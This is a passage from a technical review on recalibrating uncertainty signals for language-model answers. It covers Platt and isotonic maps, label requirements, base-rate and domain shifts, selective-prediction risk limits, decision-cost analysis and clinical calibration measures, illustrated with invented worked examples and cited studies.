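| Platt, fitted to d | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.1641 |
| Platt, fitted to the log-odds of (10d + 1)/12 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.1619 |
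| Isotonic | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.1605 |

These scores are for the same answers that the maps were fitted to, so the fitted maps look slightly better than they would on new answers. Even so, Platt scaling on d scores slightly worse than (10d + 1)/12, which scored 0.1636 without any labels. The true curve rises steeply at first and then flattens, and Platt scaling's S-shaped curve can't match that. Fitting to the log-odds helps because it stretches the low end of the scale.

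Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had a better reason to use an S-shape, because the classifiers they were recalibrating, boosted decision trees, had S-shaped reliability diagrams on all eight of their test problems. Platt scaling and isotonic regression each cut the log-loss by about 21 percent. *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) gives the usual advice that Platt scaling needs fewer labels if the true curve has the S-shape it assumes but is biased otherwise, while isotonic regression can fit any rising curve but overfits small samples.

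### How many labels it takes

The standard error of an error rate e estimated from n answers is √(e(1 − e)/n). For the top group, with a rate of 0.60, this is 0.155 with ten labelled answers and 0.049 with a hundred. With ten answers, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.90, which is too wide to tell whether the group is mostly wrong or mostly right.

Only a tenth of the answers have d = 0.8, so getting a hundred of them from a random sample means labelling about 1,000 answers. Computing d first and then labelling a hundred answers from each group takes only 400 labels. This doesn't bias the map, which depends only on the error rate within each group, but computing the base rate then requires weighting each group's error rate by the group's share of all answers.

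Low error rates take many labelled answers to confirm. If none of n labelled answers is wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Showing that unanimous answers are wrong less than 1 percent of the time therefore takes about 300 of them with no errors.

Noise in the fitted rates also raises the expected Brier score on new answers. With N labels drawn at random, each group adds about e(1 − e)/N, and the four groups together add 0.79/N. Perfect recalibration lowers the score by 0.0115, so with fewer than roughly 70 labels the binned map would on average do worse than raw d. Platt scaling has only two parameters, and its noise adds about 0.35/N, but its wrong shape adds another 0.0036 however many labels there are. It therefore does better than the binned map with fewer than roughly 120 labels and worse with more.

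Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found a much later crossover. They varied the number of labelled cases from 32 to 8,192, and Platt scaling did better than isotonic regression up to about 2,000. Their scores took many different values, so isotonic regression had many more steps to fit than the four here. About a hundred labels can still improve calibration. In *Pinocchio* (2026), which estimates the uncertainty of language models from outside, Platt scaling with that many labels cut the ECE from 0.271 to 0.050 in tests on held-out subject areas.

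Testing whether a map improves on the raw score can take more labels than fitting the map. On fresh answers like the invented ones, the Brier scores of raw d and the isotonic map differ by 0.0115, with a standard error of 0.089/√N, so a typical 95 percent interval excludes zero only after about 230 test answers. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the raw score unless a paired comparison on fresh labels establishes an improvement. Its test adopted a genuinely better score in 43 percent of 47,400 replays on stored data, compared with 15 percent for a more conventional statistical bound. Most of the adopted scores used more information than the original score and were not simple maps of it.

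### What a map of one signal can't change

A strictly increasing map leaves the AUROC unchanged, while a map with flat stretches can change it slightly by creating ties. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove the stronger result that for any cut-off on the mapped score, there is a cut-off on the raw signal that selects the same answers. An order-preserving map can therefore make the signal interpretable as a probability, but it offers no new way to separate good answers from bad.

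Requiring the map to rise can also discard information. Suppose that only 20 of the 100 answers at d = 0.8 were wrong, perhaps because many of those questions had several right answers. Isotonic regression would pool them with the answers at d = 0.4 and give all 300 a risk of 0.37, although the actual error rates are 0.45 at d = 0.4 and 0.20 at d = 0.8. This raises the Brier score by 0.0042 compared with a map that is allowed to fall. Dey and colleagues call this loss the pooling gap.

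No function of d, increasing or not, can reduce the grouping loss. Dey and colleagues measured how much relying on a single score worsens predictions of correctness on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, for four models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They trained predictors on the models' internal states and answer probabilities, then reduced each predictor to an increasing function of the original confidence score. This raised the Brier score by 0.012 to 0.017 for every model. On a set of science questions, the increase was clear for only one of the four.

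### Adding a second signal

A second signal can separate answers that have the same value on the first. Suppose another model answers the 500 unanimous questions and disagrees with 30 of the 50 wrong answers and 45 of the 450 right ones. This splits the group into 75 answers with a 40 percent error rate and 425 with an error rate under 5 percent. After recalibration, the Brier score falls from 0.1605 to 0.1526, and the AUROC rises from 0.747 to 0.784.

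Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tried this with real models in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. Their second signal was a correctness probe, a logistic regression on the model's internal state. Unlike the other model's answer in the example above, the probe is trained on errors. On TriviaQA, many answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, including wrong ones, had a semantic entropy of 0, but the probe gave these answers a range of scores.

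The probe had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy for Qwen3 (0.888 against 0.844), but a lower one for a Llama model (0.813 against 0.884). The two signals' rank correlation was moderate, between 0.34 and 0.54 across four models, so each carried some information the other lacked. A logistic regression on both signals generally improved ranking and calibration over entropy alone. The clearest exception was on the hardest medical questions, where adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably improve calibration.

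Phillips and colleagues fitted the combination to the same answers they had used to train the probe. A probe performs better on its training cases than on new ones, so the combination can give it too much weight. Fitting the combination to separate cases would be safer.

The extra information can also be the type of question. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) sorts cases into clusters and fits a separate Platt curve to each. In the invented data, this could give the simple sums and the obscure facts different risks at d = 0. But each cluster needs its own labels, so the risk estimates get noisier as the number of clusters grows.

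### When errors become rarer

A fitted map has the base rate of its labelled cases built in. Suppose the system moves to easier questions, where 5 percent of answers are wrong instead of 26 percent, while d behaves as before among right answers and among wrong ones. Bayes' rule then gives a simple correction:

new odds of error = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds).

The base-rate odds fall from 0.351 to 0.05/0.95 = 0.053, so we multiply every group's odds by 0.150. The risk falls from 60 to 18 percent for the top group and from 10 to 1.6 percent for the unanimous answers.

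Without the correction, the old map would predict errors in 22.5 percent of the new answers, more than four times the actual rate. Its Brier score would be 0.090, slightly worse than the 0.086 of raw d and far worse than the 0.0475 from giving every answer a 5 percent chance of error. Calibrating with labels from the wrong population can therefore be worse than using the raw signal with no labels.

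The correction needs only one new number. Labelling 200 random answers from the new population would estimate the 5 percent with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. It is even possible to do it without labels. If π is the new base rate, the share of unanimous answers should be

0.192π + 0.608(1 − π),

because 50 of the 260 wrong answers and 450 of the 740 right ones were unanimous. An observed share of 58.7 percent gives π = 0.05. But with 1,000 unlabelled answers the standard error of this estimate is 3.7 points, so it could hardly distinguish 5 percent from 10.

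The label-free estimate also fails if the distribution of d changes among right answers or among wrong answers. Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested a correction of this kind in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. In simulations where only the base rate changed, the correction lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214, and using the true base rates lowered it to 0.173. When they applied maps fitted on one real set of questions to another, the correction gave a worse Brier score than the raw scores in 49 percent of cases.

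### When the curve itself changes

A new subject can change how the signal relates to errors, and adjusting for the base rate is then not enough. Afrin and Shihab give a simple example. Half of the cases have a score of 0.25 and half have a score of 0.75, and both scores are calibrated. In a new subject, the two groups' error rates are swapped, so the base rate is still 50 percent but every stated probability is off by 0.5.

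Their main experiment covered eight small language models acting as judges, each of which stated a probability that another model's answer was right. This is a self-report and not a passive signal, but the problem of moving a map is the same. The answers came from eight areas, including mathematics, programming and summarisation. Each map was fitted in one area and tested in another, giving 448 transfers (1,176 with later replications). These figures show how often a map gave a worse Brier score than the raw probabilities:

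| Map | Labels from | Made worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Platt scaling | Old area, 24 answers | 34% |
| Temperature scaling | Old area, 24 answers | 13% |
| Platt scaling | New area, 16 answers | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | New area, 16 answers | 9% |

Temperature scaling here divides the log-odds of the stated probability by one fitted number. This can make the scores more or less extreme but can't shift them all upwards.

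With so few labels, some of the harm must come from noisy fits. But noise can't explain the difference between the two Platt rows, because the map fitted on fewer labels did better. For four stronger judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt maps from the old area made the score worse 55 percent of the time. These judges' raw probabilities were already better, so there was less to gain. It is therefore worth labelling cases from the new subject, even if only a few can be labelled.

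*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Platt maps fitted on any one of three datasets also lowered the calibration error on the other two, and semantic uncertainty transferred best of the signals tested. But a map can improve a badly miscalibrated raw signal and still leave it poorly calibrated, so these results don't show that one map is enough for every subject.

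On some new subjects, the signal barely separates high-risk cases from low-risk ones, and recalibration cannot fix that. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports AUROCs near 0.5 on very difficult biomedical questions, so the best possible map from signal to probability would be close to a constant there. *Pinocchio* reports a milder case, in which recalibration lowered the ECE on held-out subjects but did not restore the ranking quality lost there.

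A new model also needs a new map, and new settings may too. In Althoubi's study, the smaller Qwen3 model had the same weights with and without written reasoning, but a higher log-probability for its answers went with higher risk in one mode and lower risk in the other. An increasing map fitted in one mode would have ranked cases in the wrong order in the other.

Several methods try to adapt a map without new labels, but Afrin and Shihab prove that none can be guaranteed to work. If the error rate at some score could be either 0.25 or 0.75 and the unlabelled data look the same either way, any stated risk is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of the two cases. Label-free methods therefore depend on an assumption about what stays the same.

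Dey and colleagues train a correctness probe on labelled answers from the old subject, apply it to unlabelled answers from the new one, and fit an isotonic map to the probe's predictions. With two 3-billion-parameter models and changes of difficulty, task and subject, this lowered the average Brier score by 5 to 16 percent compared with an isotonic map from the old subject. The probe can misjudge individual answers as long as its errors average to zero at each value of the score. If its predictions are 0.08 too high everywhere, the map's will be too, however many unlabelled answers are used. On harder mathematics problems, the method clearly helped one model but did no better than the old isotonic map for the other.

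*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses agreement between answers instead of labels. When the language of the questions changed, its ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for raw token probabilities. A variant that starts from token probabilities did worse than the raw probabilities when moved from one set of mathematics problems to another, apparently because the relationship between token probabilities and agreement had changed.

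### Fitting before the signal exists

Recalibration can also adjust the model's token probabilities before sampling. Lamb and colleagues fit a single temperature to these probabilities, using about 60,000 questions with reference answers from each dataset. They then sample ten answers at that temperature and use the share of samples in the largest group as the confidence. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Natural Questions, the fitted temperature was 2.0 and the calibration error (ECE with equal-count bins) was 0.057. The error was 0.356 at temperature 1.0 and 0.158 at temperature 0.5, the two fixed temperatures used in earlier work.

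Surprisingly, a temperature of 1.0 did worse than 0.5, and the paper's labels may be swapped. Lower temperatures make samples agree more, so a model that needs a temperature of 2.0 should be most overconfident at 0.5.

Unlike a map fitted afterwards, a new sampling temperature changes the samples themselves, so it can improve the ranking. For a Qwen2.5 model on SQuAD, where the answer is in a supplied passage, the AUROC of the share of samples in the largest group rose to 0.726, from at most 0.618 at the fixed temperatures. More flexible methods, such as a separate temperature for each token position, mostly did worse.

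Calibration didn't always improve. On SQuAD, the Llama model's Brier score worsened from 0.051 or 0.056 at the fixed temperatures to 0.067. That model answered 95.5 percent of the questions correctly in a separate test. Assigning every answer a 4.5 percent risk of error would score about 0.043, so none of these versions would clearly beat the base rate.

Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, train a model to state the recalibrated risk itself, which avoids repeated sampling when the model is in use. They first compute an entropy from the similarities between sampled answers, then turn it into a risk with Platt scaling on labelled answers. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for stating a number u close to that target t:

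reward = 1 − max(0.05, |u − t|).

This training reduced the ECE from 0.420 to 0.072 on a mixture of TriviaQA and Natural Questions. A model trained with a reward based on the Brier score reached 0.157, but ranked errors slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.834 against 0.815. On GSM8K, whose mathematics problems were not part of the training, the ECEs were 0.032 and 0.333. The AUROC was about 0.67 for both, so the large difference in ECE comes almost entirely from the scale of the scores.

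The result covers one model. A weakness of the reward is that it uses absolute distance, so a model does best by stating the median target rather than the average. If a model can't tell apart three questions with targets of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, it gets the highest total reward by stating about 0.1 for all of them, although their average risk is 0.3.

### Where the signal stops being untrained

A signal is no longer untrained once any number in it is set using a record of right and wrong answers. A map that Dey and colleagues adapt to a new subject without labels from that subject still counts as trained, because their probe learned from errors on the old subject.

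The fitted temperature is harder to classify. Fitting it by log-loss on reference answers resembles a language model's ordinary training and doesn't require marking any of the model's own answers. But Lamb and colleagues also chose between versions of the fit by their Brier scores on 2,000 validation questions, which does use a record of errors.

Trying twenty untrained signals on labelled answers and keeping the best also uses the labels, even if no map is fitted. Chance probably helped the chosen signal a little on those answers, so its AUROC and calibration need checking on fresh ones.

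## Which decisions need a calibrated risk score

Some uses of an uncertainty signal need only its ranking of answers. Others also need a threshold set on labelled answers, and a few need actual probabilities. A miscalibrated signal can therefore be adequate for one use but lead to bad decisions in another.

### Choosing which answers to review

Suppose a team has time to check 100 of the 1,000 invented answers. It should check the 100 with d = 0.8, which contain 60 errors, whereas 100 random answers would contain about 26. Cubing d or dividing it by ten would select the same answers, so calibration makes no difference here.

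### Limiting the error rate of released answers

A system can also release answers with a low signal and withhold the rest, which the literature calls selective prediction. Coverage is the share of answers released, and selective risk is the error rate among them. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold rises. For d it passes through these points:

| Release answers with d up to | Coverage | Errors released | Selective risk |
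| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.100 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 110 | 0.157 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 200 | 0.222 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 260 | 0.260 |

A better ranking gives a lower curve, and many papers report the area under it (AURC). With ties in random order, the AURC is 0.139 for d, compared with 0.26 for a random ranking and 0.037 for a perfect one. A single confident mistake can distort this measure, because selective risk starts at 100 percent if the top-ranked answer is wrong. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) therefore proposes dividing the released errors by all answers, not just the released ones. For d, the area under the resulting curve is 0.0825, so released errors average about 8 percent of all answers across all levels of coverage.

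The ranking doesn't determine where to put the threshold. Suppose at most 15 percent of released answers may be wrong. The 900 answers with d up to 0.4 have an average d of 0.133, so someone who treated d as the probability of error would release them all, and 22 percent would be wrong. Only the unanimous answers meet the limit. Recalibration would show this, but so would counting the errors below each threshold in a labelled sample, which doesn't require a probability for each answer.

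Because a labelled sample is finite, Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, require an upper confidence bound on the selective risk to meet the limit. They then choose the highest threshold that passes. For 50 errors in 500 unanimous answers, the exact binomial bound at 95 percent confidence is 0.125, which passes. The simpler Hoeffding bound,

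0.10 + √(log 20 / (2 × 500)) = 0.155,

fails. Trying several thresholds gives chance more opportunities, so their theorem divides the permitted failure probability among thresholds fixed in advance. With four thresholds, the exact bound rises to 0.134. Their experiments scan every observed score without this correction, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the results.

Semantic entropy was tested on seven language models, with the labelled data split 100 times. On TriviaQA, with a 10 percent limit on the error rate, the exact bound always gave a threshold. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, that threshold released 83 percent of the answers, of which 9.1 percent were wrong. With a 5 percent limit, only 39 percent of that model's answers were released, and for one Vicuna model the bound gave no threshold in 99 of the 100 splits. For another Vicuna model, on a different question set,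 the bound gave a threshold at the 5 percent limit in only 14 splits, and the answers released in those splits had an average error rate of 5.5 percent. When a limit is nearly unattainable, the splits that meet it probably do so by chance.

A safety margin is necessary even if the limit only has to hold on average. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, construct a case in which an earlier rule that chooses the largest passing threshold exceeds its limit. As the threshold rises, each additional correct answer lowers selective risk and each wrong one raises it, so the largest passing threshold may pass only by chance. Their method starts from a threshold with a proven margin and moves only a limited number of answers beyond it. For example, if unanimous answers make up half of all answers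 and have a true error rate of 10 percent, a 15 percent limit and 1,000 labelled answers would allow the method to move at most 27 answers further.

Some risk limits cannot be met, no matter how many labels are available. No threshold on d brings the selective risk below 10 percent. Phillips and colleagues found a similar result for an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model on biomedical questions. When they tuned entropy thresholds to strict targets, the error rate of released answers stayed well above those targets.

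### Weighing the cost of a review against the cost of an error

Suppose a review incurs a loss of 1 and catches any error, while a missed error incurs a loss of 4. Leaving an answer with risk r unreviewed has an expected loss of 4r, so a review is worthwhile when r exceeds 0.25. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the general threshold as L/(L + P), where L is the loss from acting needlessly and P is the profit from acting when it is needed. Here L is 1 and P is 3, because a review that catches an error avoids a loss of 4 but incurs a loss of 1.

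If the team reads d as the risk, it reviews the 300 answers with d = 0.4 or 0.8 and misses 110 errors, for a total cost of 300 + 440 = 740. But the group at d = 0.2 has an actual error rate of 0.30, so it needs reviewing too. Adding it brings the total to 500 reviews and 50 missed errors, at a cost of 700. Reviewing everything costs 1,000, and reviewing nothing costs 1,040.

The miscalibration costs 40, all of it from one group. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, prove the general formula. A group adds to the cost only if its stated risk and its actual error rate lie on opposite sides of the threshold. With these prices, the extra cost is

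4 × |0.30 − 0.25| × 200 = 40.

The unanimous answers account for half of the ECE but add nothing to the loss, because their score of 0 and their error rate of 0.10 are both below the threshold of 0.25. According to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), ECE gives a loose upper bound on the loss from trusting miscalibrated scores. For these prices the bound is 4 × 0.10 × 1,000 = 400, ten times the actual loss.

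Moving the threshold works as well as recalibrating, provided the error rate never falls as the signal rises. Reviewing every answer with d of at least 0.2 also costs 700. But as Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out, finding the right threshold takes the same labelled data as recalibration. It also has to be found again whenever the prices change:

| Cost of a missed error | Review if risk exceeds | Total cost, raw d | Total cost, reviewing d ≥ 0.2 | Total cost, actual error rates |
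| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 500 | 600 | 500 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 740 | 700 | 700 |
| 12 | 0.083 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,000 |

At a price of 12, using raw d costs more than the 1,000 needed to review everything. Raw d would leave the unanimous answers unreviewed at any price, because their stated risk of 0 never exceeds the threshold.

According to a theorem in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025), a score is perfectly calibrated exactly when treating it as the true probability is the best way to use it, whatever the available actions and their payoffs. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) adds that a calibrated score brings "no surprises", because the expected cost matches the actual cost. With raw d, the team would expect 300 reviews and 40 missed errors, for a total cost of 460, but the actual cost would be 740.

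Improving decisions further may take more than calibration. At a price of 8, the threshold is 0.125, so a team using the calibrated score reviews none of the unanimous answers. If the team could tell the simple sums (2 percent wrong) from the obscure facts (18 percent wrong), reviewing the facts would lower the total cost from 900 to 790. At a price of 4, telling them apart would save nothing, because both error rates are below the threshold.

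### Comparing systems and adding other evidence

A ranking is valid only among scores on the same scale. In the earlier example of changing base rates, an answer with d = 0.8 had an 18 percent risk on the easy questions, while a unanimous answer had a 24 percent risk on the hard ones. A team that put both kinds of question in one review queue and sorted it by d would check them in the wrong order.

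*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes a small version of this problem. The researchers trained their classifier five times on different parts of the data and rescaled its confidence separately each time. Pooling the five sets of predictions can give a noticeably different area under the risk-coverage curve than averaging the five separate areas, because the scores in each set are on a different scale.

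Probabilities can also be combined with other evidence. Suppose a second check raises an alarm three times as often for wrong answers as for right ones, whatever the value of d. By Bayes' rule, an alarm triples the odds of error, so the risk for a unanimous answer rises from 10 to 25 percent. If the stated risk is 0, the odds are also 0, and no alarm can raise them.

### Measures from clinical risk prediction

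Doctors have long used risk scores to decide whom to treat. For such scores, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe four increasingly strict levels of calibration. Mean calibration requires only that the average stated risk equals the base rate. Weak calibration also requires that the risks are on average neither too extreme nor too moderate. Moderate calibration, the definition used here so far, requires that the stated risk matches the observed event rate at every value of the score. Strong calibration, which they call utopian, requires this match for every combination of patient characteristics.

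A common check of mean calibration divides the observed number of events by the expected number. Raw d predicts 200 errors and there are 260, so the ratio is 1.30. The calibration slope tests the spread. It is the coefficient b in a logistic regression of the outcome on the log-odds of the stated risk,

log-odds of error = a + b × log-odds of stated risk,

and a value below 1 means that the risks are too extreme. The log-odds of 0 are infinite, so d needs smoothing first. The smoothed score (10d + 1)/12 has a slope of about 0.80 and a ratio of 1.04. Neither figure guarantees a curve on the diagonal, since gaps in different places can cancel.

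Miscalibration can change treatment decisions for many patients. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of two cardiovascular risk models, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, on two million British patients. Their AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.771 and 0.776 respectively. But NICE Framingham overestimated the risk, so a treatment threshold of 20 percent would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 under QRISK2.

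To measure the effect on decisions, Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006. It rests on net benefit. If N is the number of cases and t is the risk above which a doctor would intervene,

net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t).

The factor t/(1 − t) is the harm of a needless intervention divided by the benefit of a necessary one. Here the interventions are reviews and t = 0.25, so the factor is 1/3. Net benefit is then 0.100 for raw d, 0.113 for the actual error rates, 0.013 for reviewing everything and 0 for reviewing nothing. These figures restate the cost example in different units, with each 0.001 increase in net benefit lowering the cost by 3.

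A decision curve plots a model's net benefit over the range of reasonable thresholds, alongside the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) mention a prostate cancer model that did worse than biopsying every man with a raised blood marker, because it underestimated the risk.

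A miscalibrated model can still be worth using. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024), a model called ADNEX estimated the probability of cancer for 894 women with ovarian tumours. There were 23 percent more cancers than it predicted. At a threshold of 10 percent, it flagged 414 of the 434 cancers, with 164 false alarms. That gives a net benefit of 0.44, slightly above the 0.43 from treating every tumour as cancer.

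### The dispute over calibration's usefulness

Researchers disagree about how much calibration should count in evaluating a system. A 2026 post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?*, argues that papers often credit calibration with benefits that come from discrimination. For example, it disputes the suggestion by Guo and colleagues that a calibrated diagnosis network would hand patients over to a doctor at the right times. Handing over the right patients depends on separating wrong diagnoses from correct ones, which calibration doesn't guarantee.

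The post's example is an image classifier that is right on 80 percent of one half of the images and 20 percent of the other. An overconfident score might give the two halves confidences of 0.9 and 0.7. A threshold of 0.8 would select the better half. But the confidences average 0.8, so someone who wanted 80 percent accuracy and trusted the score would accept the full set and get 50 percent. On this view, calibration is useful for predicting average results and setting thresholds without new labels, but a good ranking is enough if labels are available.

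Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, object to evaluating systems by ranking alone. They call it a major flaw of AURC that it ignores overestimated and underestimated risks, because users need to interpret the numbers. Developers often don't know what a rejected answer will cost each user, so they propose averaging over the possible costs. Let an accepted error cost 1 and a rejection cost γ. A user who trusts the stated risk r rejects the answer when r exceeds γ. With every γ from 0 to 1 weighted equally, the average cost is

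r²/2 + E(1 − r).

Doubling this gives (r − E)² + E, so the average over a data set is the Brier score plus the error rate. (This is the version for open-ended answers with n = 1. Setting n = 0 penalizes confident errors much more heavily, and the paper recommends it where errors have severe consequences.) The result is 0.432 for raw d and 0.4205 for the actual error rates.

Estienne and colleagues tested two confidence scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on 455 trivia questions. The scores had almost the same AURC, 0.024 for confidence stated in words and 0.025 for the probability of the answer. With n = 0, the new measure was 0.462 for the stated confidence and 0.272 for the answer probability, so the answer probability was a much better guide for users who take the numbers literally. Estienne and colleagues also warn against comparing AUROC or ECE between systems that give different answers.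 Each system is tested on its own errors, so a higher AUROC may only mean that those errors were easier to spot.

The two positions overlap more than they appear to. Estienne and colleagues accept that their measure may not suit users who tune a threshold on labelled data and don't need to interpret the score. According to the ICLR post, calibration is unnecessary in that case but matters when no labels are available at the point of use. The disagreement is over which situation to treat as normal. A company with a fixed review policy can tune a threshold, but a developer whose users all have different costs can't tune one for each of them.

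### Groups of cases and the single case

Even a perfectly calibrated risk of 10 percent is the error rate of a group of answers. A unanimous answer to a sum belongs to one group with 10 percent errors, another with 2 percent, and narrower groups such as long sums about money. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains that using everything known about a case doesn't solve the problem, because the group soon becomes too small to estimate a rate.

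In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour was malignant, varying the training sample, modelling method, measurement definitions and hospital. They then applied every model to the same 100 patients. With 10,000 training cases per model, the average AUROC was above 0.9. Yet the middle 95 percent of a patient's risk estimates spanned 0.39 on average, and 0.99 for one patient. When only the training sample varied, the average span was 0.04, so more data would not have removed most of the disagreement.

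At a 10 percent threshold for surgery, on average 11 percent of the models disagreed with the majority about a patient. Barreñada and colleagues still think it is reasonable to use such a model if it improves outcomes across the population, but they want doctors to discuss the uncertainty with each patient. Likewise, in the cost example, the saving of 40 justifies reviewing all 200 answers at d = 0.2, even though 140 of them are right.
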